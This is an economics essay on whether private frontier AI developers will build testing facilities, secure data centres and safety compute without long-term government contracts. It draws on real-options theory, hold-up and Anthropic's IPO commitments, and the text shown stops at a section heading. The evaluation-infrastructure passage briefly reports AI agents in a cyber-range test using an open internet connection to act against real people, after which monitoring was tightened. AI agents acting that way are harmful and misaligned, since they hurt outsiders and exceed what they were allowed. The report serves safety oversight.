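# Whether private frontier AI developers will build safety-relevant capacity without long-term government contracts

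## What is safety-relevant capacity, and who would pay for it?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Safety-relevant capacity means the facilities, computing power and standing teams needed to study, test, secure or monitor advanced AI. It includes isolated environments for testing what models can do and guarded buildings that protect them from theft, and it takes months or years to build.

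Long construction times make safety-relevant capacity hard to fund. Suppose a firm is considering building a guarded facility where outside experts could examine the most capable models. Construction would take two years. Two developers and a government testing body might use it, but none has signed a contract. If the firm builds now, it may end up with a facility that nobody rents, but if it waits for a contract, its customers will get the facility two years after they discover they need it. A government could solve this problem by signing a ten-year contract. It is less clear that it has to, since developers have money and their own reasons to want safe models, and might build the capacity without being prompted.

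Demand is hard to predict even for computing power, which sells well. Muppidi and Huang report in *Future in motion* that Anthropic was running short of it in late 2025, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the company's future needs as a "cone of uncertainty" so wide that some mistake was hard to avoid. Demand is even less certain for a firm with three possible customers. How much a mistake costs depends on what else the owner can do with the facility. Redeployable capacity, unlike single-purpose capacity, can earn money in another use if its first purpose fails. Most facilities are a mixture of the two, so it is useful to estimate how much of the money an owner could get back.

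### General training clusters

A training cluster is a large group of linked AI chips, with its building and power supply, on which a developer trains models or runs research. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, a standard Nvidia rack, or cabinet, holds 72 chips and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, so it needs liquid cooling. OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, will use as much electricity as Seattle and cost about $32 billion to build and equip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is for computer hardware and $14 billion for everything else.

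Estimates of the build time differ mostly because they are measured from different starting points. Epoch AI estimates 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt, based partly on the builders' own projections. Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center* reports 18 to 24 months for the shell of the building, but cites the property firm JLL for an average wait of four years between requesting power from the utility and receiving it. The research firm SemiAnalysis allows more than four years from land purchase to delivery. Two years is therefore a fair estimate for a builder who already has land and a source of power (at Abilene, on-site gas generation), but too short for most others.

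Training clusters have relatively many buyers: the developer that ordered the cluster, rival developers and ordinary cloud customers. In a passage of its share prospectus that Willison (2026) reproduced, SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, explains that its Colossus sites can serve its own models, such as Grok 5, while it rents capacity at the same sites to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Training clusters are thus largely redeployable, though some chips are easier to redeploy than others. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, relaying a report in Fortune, cites Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA, who sees a higher re-leasing risk in Google's specialised chips than in Nvidia's because fewer customers can use them.

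Training clusters belong in the comparison, though they are not safety measures in themselves, because safety research runs on the same machines and because they are the clearest example of developers committing large sums years ahead.

### Computing power for safety research

Safety researchers train small models to see which methods produce deceit, look inside large ones to find out how they reach their answers, and run thousands of trials to learn how they behave under pressure. All of this work uses the same chips that serve customers. An organisation sets aside capacity for it by allocating each team a number of hours on a cluster for the month.

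The allocation of an existing cluster can change overnight. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* quotes Anthropic as saying it runs its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". The company does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers. New capacity has to be ordered or built, and Anthropic has bought it 12 to 18 months before using it. A public body starting from nothing needs somewhat longer. University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack* describes how the builders of the Isambard-AI supercomputer had neither a data centre nor an operating team in late 2023, and launched less than two years later. Isambard-AI belongs to a national programme whose grants of computing time range from up to 10,000 chip-hours for newcomers to a million for large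 scientific missions.

Developers could pay for computing capacity for their own staff, and governments could pay for it for researchers outside the companies. This capacity can be switched almost perfectly to other uses. A developer therefore risks little by assigning chips to safety research, because it could quickly sell their use to paying customers instead. But the researchers may lose the chips just as quickly, especially at a company where demand exceeds supply, as Anthropic says is true of its own. A public contract for safety computing would mostly buy a commitment to use chips for safety research, since the developer would have the chips anyway.

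### Evaluation infrastructure

Evaluation infrastructure consists of the isolated test environments, secure computers, laboratories and staff used to find out what a model can do and how it behaves. One common piece is the cyber range, a simulated computer network in which an AI agent gets a task such as finding a protected piece of data. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, runs the agents in virtual machines that separate them from its other systems, according to its *Incident Report*. After a test in July 2026 in which agents used a deliberately open internet connection to act against real people and organisations, the institute began building finer network controls and live monitoring of each run. The developers of the model in *Thomson* (2026) instead used a separate cluster for tests of AI agents, with no route to the internet or to internal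 systems, because such tests execute code that the model has written.

What an outside tester needs depends on the depth of access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, distinguish black-box access, in which the tester sends questions and reads answers, from white-box access, in which the tester can examine the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), training data and documentation. Grey-box access lies between the two. Most outside testing is still black-box, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), and black-box testing needs only an ordinary connection. A tester who needs the weights must either hold a copy of the model, which a spy could steal, or work where the developer keeps it.

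This requires little hardware. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes enlarging CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing body, and giving it a secure cluster. The memo cites an estimate of 128 to 512 chips, compared with the 16,000 Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. The whole institution would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Building would start after a year of preparation, with full operation some time after month 18. Steady funding matters more for a facility like this than finding someone to build it, because each year of operation costs roughly half as much as the set-up, presumably in large part for the 80 to 150 technical staff.

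Cryptography may remove part of the need for this capacity. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a test of a proprietary frontier-class model without the developer handing over the weights or the testers revealing their questions. As models grow, though, the method will need whole clusters of specially protected machines, which someone will still have to provide.

Evaluation infrastructure has few customers. Developers test their own models and also use outside organisations, such as METR, Apollo Research and Irregular. Governments test through bodies like UK AISI and CAISI. If they all stopped paying, the owner could rent out the chips within days. The simulated networks, the secret test questions and the team that knows how to use them would be worth much less because they have almost no other use, and a dispersed team is slow to reassemble.

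### Highly secured data centres

The highest level on the RAND Corporation's scale for protecting AI models is Security Level 5 (SL5), protection against priority operations by the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft, describes a facility that would meet it. The facility's network has no outside connection. Its walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, shielded to stop radio signals from leaking, with no windows unless safety codes require them. People enter through pairs of interlocking doors, and nobody may be alone in the protected area. The weights of the most sensitive models are kept in an inner enclave with a physical limit on how fast data can leave, so that even a successful intruder could not steal a model quickly. The chips need security features that current chips only partly have.

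Most of this work has to start early, because chip makers take years to design new security features into their products and builders have to plan radio shielding before pouring concrete. The task force behind the draft wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. Epoch AI points out that size makes this harder, because a gigawatt site involves thousands of construction workers from many firms, who would all need vetting, and its cooling equipment is visible from space.

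Nevo, who helped devise the scale, writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier models and defend them at this level. Nevo estimates that full-scale construction would cost tens of billions of dollars and proposes starting with small pilots that can run models but not train them. The possible customers are government agencies that handle secret work or test dangerous models, and a developer close to automating its own AI research, which is the main use that Thiergart and colleagues have in mind.

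The chips in such a centre are valuable for other uses, but an ordinary customer would pay nothing for security features such as radio shielding or double doors. An isolated network also cannot serve the public over the internet unless it is reconnected, which removes the protection. The single-purpose part is therefore the extra cost of a secured centre over a plain one, plus whatever speed and convenience the restrictions take away. A developer deciding whether to build would weigh that difference rather than the full price of the centre.

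### The contracts and guarantees

A long-term contract fixes a buyer, a price and a quantity for long enough that the seller can recover much of what it spent on building. Whether a contract does this depends more on its exit clause than on its end date. SpaceX's agreement with Anthropic runs to May 2029, but either side may leave on 90 days' notice, as the prospectus passage in Willison shows. A lender deciding whether to finance a building can therefore count on little more than three months of that income.

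A take-or-pay contract requires the buyer to pay for an agreed amount even if it uses less. Such contracts are common in energy, and *Take-or-pay Conditions in Gas Supply Agreements* (2014) explains that the customer must either accept certain quantities of gas or pay for them anyway. Anthropic has agreed to similar terms with Google for computing power. Its prospectus, quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, states, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." An availability payment is similar. It is a regular fee for keeping capacity ready, as when a town pays for a fire station in a year without fires. Under an advance market commitment, the buyer makes a binding promise to purchase a product at a set price if someone develops it and it meets a stated standard.

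These arrangements protect a builder against owning a stranded asset, an investment that cannot earn back its cost because demand, prices or rules changed after construction. For example, a test laboratory built to satisfy a law would be a stranded asset if the next parliament repealed that law.

Under a loan guarantee, often called a backstop, the government promises to repay the lenders if the borrower cannot. Companies make similar promises. According to UA.News, banks and investors are financing Broadcom chips for lease to Anthropic, and if Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom will cover the gap between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and the price that the used equipment fetches. With $10 billion outstanding and equipment that sells for $5 billion, Broadcom would owe $2.25 billion and the financiers would bear the other $2.75 billion. A guarantee makes borrowing cheaper but, unlike a take-or-pay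 contract, does not provide a customer.

### Three roles of government

News reports often run together three quite different things under the heading of government support for AI.

A government may buy AI services, such as chatbots for civil servants or image analysis for an army. Nevo cites figures showing that the value of AI-related US federal contracts rose to $4.6 billion in the year to August 2023. Such purchases add to developers' revenue, but they don't produce a test laboratory unless the contract requires one. A defence ministry that requires a specially secured data centre for its models, for example, pays for that security through the price of the service.

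A government may fund safety capacity directly, either by paying a private supplier or by running its own. UK AISI has £66 million a year and priority access to public computing power worth over £1.5 billion. Taxpayers then pay for the testing or protection, and the capacity lasts as long as the government funds it.

A government may also underwrite private debt, by lending or by guaranteeing others' loans. The US Department of Energy's *Learn more about Loans* lists both options. Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration announces $17.5 billion in loans* reports that in June 2026 the department committed that sum for parts for ten nuclear reactors, whose electricity data centres might buy. Utilities would own the plants, and the government need not buy any of the power. If the customers failed to appear and the borrowers could not repay, the public would share the loss. Such an arrangement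 does not in itself make AI safer, although a government could attach a condition that did.

The payment terms of a public contract show which side bears the risk that demand will be lower than expected. World Bank guidance on public-private partnerships ties the allocation of that risk to how much the private partner can influence demand, for example by improving the service. The operator of a test facility could win some customers by doing good work, but it cannot control whether a legislature makes testing compulsory.

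### What would count as evidence

Announcements are weak evidence of capacity. SemiAnalysis warns that new data-centre companies often publicise enormous sites before ordering the equipment that takes longest to arrive. Epoch AI instead looks for cleared land, then for the first sign of a live electrical load. A similar test suits safety capacity, based on whether a team is at work, a cluster is running or a building is in use.

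If developers have built a kind of capacity with no apparent public buyer, that is evidence that they will build it without a long-term government contract. The evidence is weaker if the capacity has a profitable second use, since the developer may have built it for that, and weaker still if the developer hoped for a public customer later.

If capacity is missing even though people recognise the need for it, that suggests developers won't build it without long-term government contracts. The recognition should be on record, for example in a developer's own safety policy or in a standard that its security staff helped to write. Capacity may also be missing because it is too early to expect it. The people calling for an SL5 centre are aiming for 2028 or 2029, so nobody should expect a finished one in 2026, but preparatory steps such as choosing a site or negotiating with chip makers should be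 visible by now.

The most direct evidence that public contracts are needed would be capacity that appeared only after a government signed one. Even then, the builder may have intended to go ahead anyway, so it helps to compare the case with similar firms or countries that had no contract. A law that requires developers to have their models tested also creates paying customers for testers, without any public money. Capacity that follows such a law therefore shows that government action was needed, but not that a government contract was.

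## When does a firm build before it has a buyer?

### Net present value

In an example with invented figures, a guarded testing facility costs $1 billion and has a few possible customers but no signed contract. Demand is equally likely to be high or low. The facility's future income is worth $1.6 billion if demand is high and $0.2 billion if it is low.

These values are discounted because a dollar today can earn a return, which makes it worth more than a dollar next year. At a discount rate of 10%, $1.10 next year is worth $1 now. A project's net present value is its discounted expected income minus its cost, and the textbook rule is to invest if this is above zero. The testing facility fails this test because its income is worth $0.9 billion on average, which is $0.1 billion less than it costs to build.

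Now suppose the owner can rent the building and its chips to ordinary cloud customers if few customers want tests. The low case is then worth $0.6 billion instead of $0.2 billion. Average income rises to $1.1 billion, so building the facility yields an average gain of $0.1 billion. By the textbook rule, the firm should build at once.

### The option value of waiting

But the firm can also wait a year and build only if demand is high. It then has an even chance of gaining $0.6 billion, which is worth $0.3 billion on average, or about $0.27 billion after a year's discounting, compared with $0.1 billion from building now. Waiting is worth more because it avoids the $0.4 billion the firm would lose if it built now and demand turned out to be low. The difference of about $0.17 billion is the option value of waiting, which is what a firm gains by delaying an irreversible investment until it knows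 more about demand.

McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, worked out how large this value can be when a project's prospects keep changing. They begin with a canal through the Everglades. A government that digs the canal cannot restore the ecology afterwards, whereas a government that postpones it can still dig later. In their basic model the cost F is fixed, and the value V of the finished project moves at random, with average growth α and variance σ² a year. If the interest rate is r and investors care only about average returns, the firm should build once V reaches

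F × ε / (ε − 1), where ε is the positive solution of ½σ²ε(ε − 1) + αε = r.

With no expected growth and with variance and interest both at 2%, the equation reduces to ε(ε − 1) = 2. Then ε is 2, and the firm should wait until the project is worth double its cost. These assumptions are not extreme, since a variance of 2% means a standard deviation of about 14% a year, and McDonald and Siegel give 20% for the stock market. The published version, McDonald and Siegel (1986), also finds a factor of two for risk-averse investors with well-diversified holdings. After older models had failed to explain how much firms invest, Dixit and Pindyck built a general theory of investment on irreversible spending and continuing uncertainty in *Investment under Uncertainty*.

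A firm has more reason for caution when a project takes years to build. In *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*, Majd and Pindyck (1987) found that even moderate uncertainty about the finished project's value could lead a firm using the simple net-present-value rule to grossly overinvest in such projects.

If a firm could always recover its full cost, waiting would have no value, as McDonald and Siegel point out. In the example, a facility worth $1 billion even in the low case would gain the firm $0.3 billion if built now and $0.27 billion if built later. Building now and waiting are equally good when the facility is worth about $0.95 billion in the low case. A developer could move computing power from safety research to other uses with almost no loss, so uncertain demand does not explain well why a developer would fail to provide it. Uncertain demand better explains why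 a developer would not construct a radio-shielded building or hire a team of specialist testers.

A firm that waits may still build later. It would lose $0.1 billion by building the single-purpose version of the facility now, but waiting is worth $0.27 billion because the firm then never builds in the low case. Half the time, the firm builds the facility a year late, and otherwise it never builds it.

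How far real firms behave this way is less certain. In *Economic Instability and Aggregate Investment*, Pindyck and Solimano (1993) compared investment across developing and industrialised countries and found that uncertainty about returns affected it as the theory predicts, but only moderately, and most in developing countries. Their data cover whole economies, so they provide little evidence about a firm considering a single unusual building.

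### When rivals make waiting expensive

The example so far assumes that waiting only delays the project by a year. Suppose instead that rivals open their own facilities during that year and sign up the best customers, so that the high case is worth only $1.1 billion to a firm that waits. Waiting then gives the firm an even chance of gaining $0.1 billion, which is worth about $0.05 billion today. Building the redeployable facility now still gains $0.1 billion, so the firm builds.

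McDonald and Siegel treat competition similarly, considering a firm whose project loses value on average as rivals enter and an innovator whose product others can eventually copy. If the project loses 5% of its value a year, with variance and interest still at 2%, the firm should build when the project is worth about 20% more than its cost, rather than 100% more. If it loses 25% a year, the required margin is only 4%. A risk that a better product will suddenly make the project worthless also lowers the margin, because a firm that waits may earn nothing.

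Fear of rivals does not give a firm reason to build a project that would lose money on average. The single-purpose facility still loses an average of $0.1 billion if the firm builds now, and waiting is still worth $0.05 billion. Competition for customers can therefore explain why firms hurry to build training clusters, which have many possible users, but it does not imply that they will hurry to build single-purpose test laboratories.

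### Hold-up

A firm may also decline to build when it is sure of demand. Suppose demand for the single-purpose facility is certain to be high but comes entirely from one developer, which values the facility's services at $1.6 billion. The firm can refuse any offer below the $1 billion construction cost before it builds, but once it has built, the developer can renegotiate, knowing that nobody else would pay more than $0.2 billion. If the two sides split the difference, they settle on $0.9 billion and the firm loses $0.1 billion. This is hold-up, a buyer's power to force down the price once the seller has sunk money into something only that buyer wants. Waiting a year to build would not help, because the buyer would gain the same power whenever construction finished. A second use for the facility would reduce that power. If the facility could earn $0.6 billion elsewhere, the two sides would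 settle on $1.1 billion and the firm would make $0.1 billion.

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) illustrates the argument with a printing press. The press costs $4,000 a day to pay off and $1,500 a day to run, and a publisher has agreed to pay $5,500 a day, so the owner just breaks even. The best offer from any other publisher is $3,500. Once the press is installed, the first publisher can claim that business is bad and cut the payment to slightly more than $3,500, and the owner will still earn more by accepting than by switching. If no other publisher wanted the press, the payment could fall to about $2,500, because moving the press elsewhere would bring in only $1,000 a day after running costs.

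The seller can exploit the buyer too. A newspaper publisher with no other press nearby would lose a lot from even a short stoppage, so the press's owner can threaten to stop printing and demand more. The only laboratory able to run a required test would have similar power over a developer about to release a model.

Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, describes the change in bargaining power more generally. Many firms may bid for a job, but once the winner has invested in assets that it cannot redeploy without losing value, buyer and seller depend on each other, even when the contract comes up for renewal. Williamson notes that a firm can protect itself by choosing a less specialised design, in exchange for somewhat worse performance. For a testing facility, this might mean a laboratory that has weaker shielding than the tests need but that the owner could easily turn back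 into an ordinary data centre.

Another solution is for one company to be both buyer and supplier. A developer that runs its own test laboratory has no outside supplier to exploit or be exploited by, though outsiders may then trust the results less. Companies can also rely on reputation, since a buyer that cheats loses future business. Klein and colleagues point out that this works only if the future business is worth more than the gain from cheating, and that it can fail once both sides know which deal will be their last. Reputation is probably weak protection for a facility with one customer and one big contract.

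The remaining option is a long-term contract with a fixed price, which protects the parties only to the extent that it is enforced. Klein and colleagues cite the American company Westinghouse, which cancelled its contracts to supply uranium. Nearly three years later, the lawsuits were still unresolved, and the customers that had settled had accepted substantially less than their contracts promised.

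### The evidence for hold-up

Economists dispute the most famous example of hold-up. In 1919 General Motors signed a ten-year contract to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body at cost plus 17.6%. Demand for closed bodies then rose sharply. According to Klein and colleagues, General Motors came to see the price as too high, Fisher refused to build plants next to its customer's, and General Motors resolved the conflict by buying the rest of Fisher in 1926. Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber (2000) reply in *The Fable of Fisher Body* that General Motors had already owned 60% of Fisher since 1919 and that the two companies' dealings showed trust rather than opportunism. In a later paper, excerpted in *Ben Klein's Reply to Coase* (2007), Klein maintained that Fisher did hold up General Motors, in 1922.

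Energy markets offer better evidence because they have many similar contracts to compare. Joskow (1987), in *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, studied 277 contracts between American coal suppliers and electric utilities and found that the two sides signed longer contracts when relationship-specific investments mattered more. This fits the idea that companies use long contracts to guard against hold-up.

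*Holding Up Green Energy* (Ryan 2022) measures the cost of the risk that a government buyer won't honor its contract. Indian solar companies bid in auctions for contracts to sell power, typically for 25 years. The final buyers are state-owned electricity distributors, many of which are chronically short of money and have a record of paying late or reopening contracts. In some auctions the solar company signs with the state distributor, and in others with the central government, which passes the power on to the same distributors but pays more reliably. Ryan could therefore compare similar plants, built by the same companies in the same states, under safer and riskier contracts.

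*Holding up Green Energy* (Ryan, 2026) estimates that the risk of dealing with an average state raised solar prices by 10%. This premium disappeared when the central government acted as intermediary. Companies that also owned coal or other thermal plants in the same state charged almost no premium, presumably because they could threaten to withhold that power if the state defaulted. This suggests that companies feared deliberate default rather than a state's inability to pay. Ryan's model implies that if the central government became as risky a buyer as an average state, companies would supply about 20% less solar power.

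Solar panels became cheaper during this period, which made the problem worse because a state tied to an old contract could see new projects offering the same power for less. Computing hardware loses value in a similar way. A government that signed a ten-year contract for a secure cluster would probably face the same temptation by the fourth or fifth year, although the shielded building around the cluster would lose value more slowly.

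### How large a guarantee is enough?

A government could promise to top up the firm's income from the single-purpose facility if demand is low, perhaps through a take-or-pay contract. Without the promise, the firm would receive $0.2 billion in the low case. To profit on average, it needs more than $0.4 billion in that case, because half of $1.6 billion plus half of $0.4 billion just covers the $1 billion cost.

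That guarantee does not make the firm build now, because waiting is still worth $0.27 billion. For building now to be worth more than waiting, the firm needs a guarantee of about $0.95 billion if demand is low. Offering the same guarantee to a firm that builds later would not change this, because a firm that knew demand was low would not spend $1 billion to collect $0.95 billion.

| If the firm waits | Low-case income needed to build now | Government's payment if demand is low | Government's average cost |
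|---|---|---|---|
| it loses the chance to build | $0.40 billion | $0.20 billion | $0.10 billion |
| rivals cut the high case to $1.1 billion | $0.49 billion | $0.29 billion | $0.15 billion |
| it loses only a year | $0.95 billion | $0.75 billion | $0.37 billion |

The guarantee in the bottom row is expensive because the government covers nearly the whole loss if demand is low, while the firm keeps the entire $0.6 billion gain if demand is high. A guarantee costs much less when the firm already has a reason to hurry. A government could create some of that urgency, for example by offering the contract only once, as long as firms believed it would not make a better offer later.

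A contract of this kind moves the risk of low demand from the firm to the public without making demand more certain, so the facility may still stand half empty. If the courts or the government's reputation make the promise credible, the contract also addresses hold-up, because the two sides settle the price before the firm sinks its money.

### Benefits that nobody buys

So far we have assumed that customers receive all of the facility's benefits, but a test that finds a dangerous flaw also protects people who never bought anything from the developer. Economists call such side effects externalities. Williamson recounts that most economists once agreed with Arthur Pigou that governments had to correct harmful externalities, until Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that the people affected could reach a bargain themselves if bargaining cost nothing. Coase also stressed that bargaining does have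 costs. Millions of people who would each gain slightly from safer models cannot negotiate with the owner of a laboratory, but a government can pay on their behalf.

Suppose everyone knows that demand will be low. The single-purpose facility will earn $0.2 billion from its customers and be worth another $0.9 billion to outsiders. The total of $1.1 billion exceeds the facility's cost, so society would gain from it. But a long-term contract at the ordinary price of testing would not get it built, because it would guarantee only the $0.2 billion that was never in doubt. The government would have to add at least $0.8 billion for the benefit to outsiders. A ten-year contract in which public bodies commit to the tests they would have bought anyway makes those purchases certain but does not pay for that benefit.

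A public benefit does not always justify building early. If high and low demand are equally likely and the firm loses only a year by waiting, a guarantee that makes it build now costs the government $0.37 billion on average. Without the guarantee, the public would have a 50% chance of getting the benefit, and would get it a year later. The guarantee is therefore worth its price only if the public benefit exceeds about $0.68 billion. That threshold would be lower if much of the benefit came in the first year, as it might for a facility that could test dangerous models before their release.

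How much of the benefit a developer captures depends on the type of capacity. It captures part of the value of testing its own models, since an accident would drive away customers and perhaps lead to lawsuits. It captures less of the value of published safety research, which competitors can copy. Security also protects others, who may suffer much of the harm from a theft.

Competition can make a developer less willing to build safety-relevant capacity. Suppose two developers would each accept a $100 million loss on a safety laboratory if the other built one too. A developer that builds alone loses another $300 million in business to its competitor, which has spent its money on a better product. Each may therefore hold back for fear of building alone, even though both would prefer that they both build. A rule requiring both to build would remove this fear without public money, while a contract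 with only one would have to make up the $300 million.

None of this proves that a government should step in. Williamson criticises analysts who find failures in private markets and then assume that public action works perfectly. Williamson instead asks whether someone can describe a feasible alternative and put it into practice with an expected gain, after counting the cost of the change. For a public testing contract, that cost includes writing the specification and checking that the capacity is ready.

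### Where the arithmetic misleads

The example assumes that by waiting a year, the firm learns whether there will be demand for testing. But that demand may depend on a law that is still years away, or on customers seeing a working laboratory before they commit to using one. If the firm would learn nothing by waiting a year, the redeployable facility is worth building at once, because delay only postpones its $0.1 billion gain, while the single-purpose facility is still a loss.

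Firms also misjudge demand. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, count uncertainty about future AI demand among the medium-term risks to the economy. Suppose a firm puts the chance of high demand at 70% when it is really 50%. It will expect to gain $0.18 billion by building the single-purpose facility, and if it also fears that rivals will cut the high case to $1.1 billion, it will build at once. The public then gets a facility without a contract, and investors bear an average loss of $0.1 billion that they did not expect. They may not repeat the mistake, so one such facility is weak evidence that firms will build more.

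Some firms build for reasons that do not appear in the facility's own accounts. They may want to discourage a rival from entering the market, secure a scarce grid connection before others do, or persuade a regulator that they can be trusted. McDonald and Siegel's model omits these motives because competitors in it arrive whatever the firm does. If these advantages were worth another $0.2 billion to the parent company, an average loss of $0.1 billion on the single-purpose facility would become an average gain of $0.1 billion.

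The example allows only building or waiting, but firms can also divide a project into steps. Suppose rivals threaten to take the best customers. By spending an extra $0.05 billion now on land, permits and a power connection, the firm can wait a year before deciding whether to build and still open early enough to keep the full $1.6 billion if demand proves high. This plan is worth about $0.22 billion for either the redeployable or the single-purpose facility, compared with $0.1 billion for building the redeployable one at once. A government that wants the capacity quickly might do better to pay for these preparations than to guarantee the whole building.

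## How do developers finance training clusters today?

Private firms are building training clusters on a huge scale, which fits the earlier reasoning that they would build early because many customers can use the clusters and rivals are in a hurry. In July 2026 Wall Street analysts expected about $730 billion of capital spending on AI that year, up from a forecast of $485 billion in January, according to The Next Web (2026). But the firms that build for Anthropic and OpenAI mostly have a customer already, because the developer has committed to years of use. The developer bears the risk, since many of its own customers have made no such commitment. Much of the largest capacity therefore already depends on long-term contracts, with a private company as the buyer, a role that a government might play for safety-relevant capacity.

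### From a signature to a cluster

Anthropic's share prospectus, first published on 26 October 2026, describes in unusual detail how a developer finances its computing power. Anthropic books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so the supplier first has to find the money for chips and buildings. The supplier can spend its own cash, sell bonds or shares, or borrow against the payments that Anthropic has promised. Anthropic pays for capacity "as compute becomes available to us", according to a passage of the prospectus that Tom's Hardware quotes.

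A lender that finances construction wants to know whether the supplier will finish on time and whether the developer will then have to pay. Under Anthropic's contracts, the supplier bears most of the risk of construction problems. Nscale, a cloud company, can bill Anthropic only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. Either side can cancel $34.9 billion of Anthropic's contract with Lambda, another cloud company, if Lambda fails to secure a lease on the building in time. Once a supplier delivers, Anthropic generally has to pay, so it bears most of the risk that its customers won't need the capacity.

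Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) explains that many of those customers pay only for what they use. Anthropic's sales can therefore change quickly while its computing costs stay fixed. So far this has helped the company, whose revenue per dollar of computing rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 as new customers filled capacity it had already bought.

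Booking too little computing capacity is also expensive. When demand exceeded Anthropic's capacity in the third quarter of 2026, the company bought $5 billion of short-term computing at a much higher price than it pays under its long-term contracts, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). A developer that waits until demand is certain may have to pay more for the same chips or turn customers away, which is a strong reason to commit early.

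### What Anthropic has promised to pay

The first public version of Anthropic's IPO prospectus left the total of its commitments blank. Anthropic disclosed commitments of $895.4 billion in an amendment on 2 November, with about $70 billion due within 12 months, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, published by Boston 25 News. An amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Nearly all of the commitments are for computing and infrastructure, and the payments run until 2045.

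The payments are concentrated in the early years, with about half the total due by the end of 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). After the first year's $70.7 billion, that leaves roughly $380 billion for the next three and a quarter years, or about $117 billion a year. The other half, spread over 2031 to 2045, averages $30 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate, so sales at their present level would not cover the payments due in the late 2020s.

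Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It expected another $84.6 billion from its share offering and a private placement, assuming a price in the middle of the $70 to $78 range. The Associated Press reported that the shares sold for $83 on 19 November. If Anthropic's payments between late 2027 and 2030 were evenly spread, the two sums would cover them until about the end of 2028 without using revenue. After that, the company would depend on growth or new investors.

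Several other totals appeared in the press that autumn. They differ partly because Anthropic kept signing contracts and partly because they count different things.

| Total | Basis | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | Confidential draft, reported in September | Expected spending with six partners, including contracts that Anthropic can cancel |
| Over $600 billion | Later draft, reported in October | Contracts signed by then, with up to $150 billion more under negotiation |
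| Up to $807 billion | Press tallies of the public prospectus, October | Named deals at their highest value, including some with no fixed price |
| $895.4 billion | Amendment of 2 November | Anthropic's own total of purchase commitments and leases |
| $900.9 billion | Amendment of 10 November | The same, updated |

The $518 billion figure comes from a Reuters report in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. The figure of over $600 billion comes from a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic's Updated S-1* (2026). The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) attributes the $807 billion figure to a New York Times tally and notes that some of the agreements are conditional.

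Tom's Hardware got the same upper figure by adding up the named deals, including $125 billion to $150 billion for Google's chips from 2028 to 2031 and about $20 billion for AMD's chips. Anthropic leaves both out of its total because neither has a fixed dollar commitment. Without them, the named deals come to about $640 billion, so at least $250 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion total must come from elsewhere. Some of that may be interest on leases, and some must come from agreements that Anthropic has not described individually.

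Reuters found that about 80% of the $518 billion was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Four contracts add up to about that share: $161.2 billion for equipment leases connected with the chip company Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $31.4 billion for Microsoft. The rest is up to $84.5 billion for SpaceX's clusters and about $20 billion for AMD. The non-cancellable or payable share was similar a month later. The SpaceX contract, the only large one that Anthropic could leave just by giving notice, had grown to as much as $120.5 billion, but this was still only about 19% of the named deals with stated amounts.

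### The minimum bill from Amazon

Anthropic's contract with Amazon is a take-or-pay deal like the one with Google, and commits Anthropic to paying at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach.

A guaranteed minimum lets Amazon build for a single customer. Its Rainier campus in Indiana is dedicated to training and running Anthropic's models. At the end of 2025, the campus had the computing power of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

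Amazon also helps Anthropic pay. It has invested $13 billion in the company since 2023, has an option to invest $20 billion more and has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in financing, in instalments tied to computing-capacity milestones. Some of the money Anthropic pays Amazon may therefore have come from Amazon. Anthropic's promise to pay is still binding, but it is weaker evidence of demand from outside the industry than a same-sized contract with an unconnected customer.

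### Leasing chips from a company that banks finance

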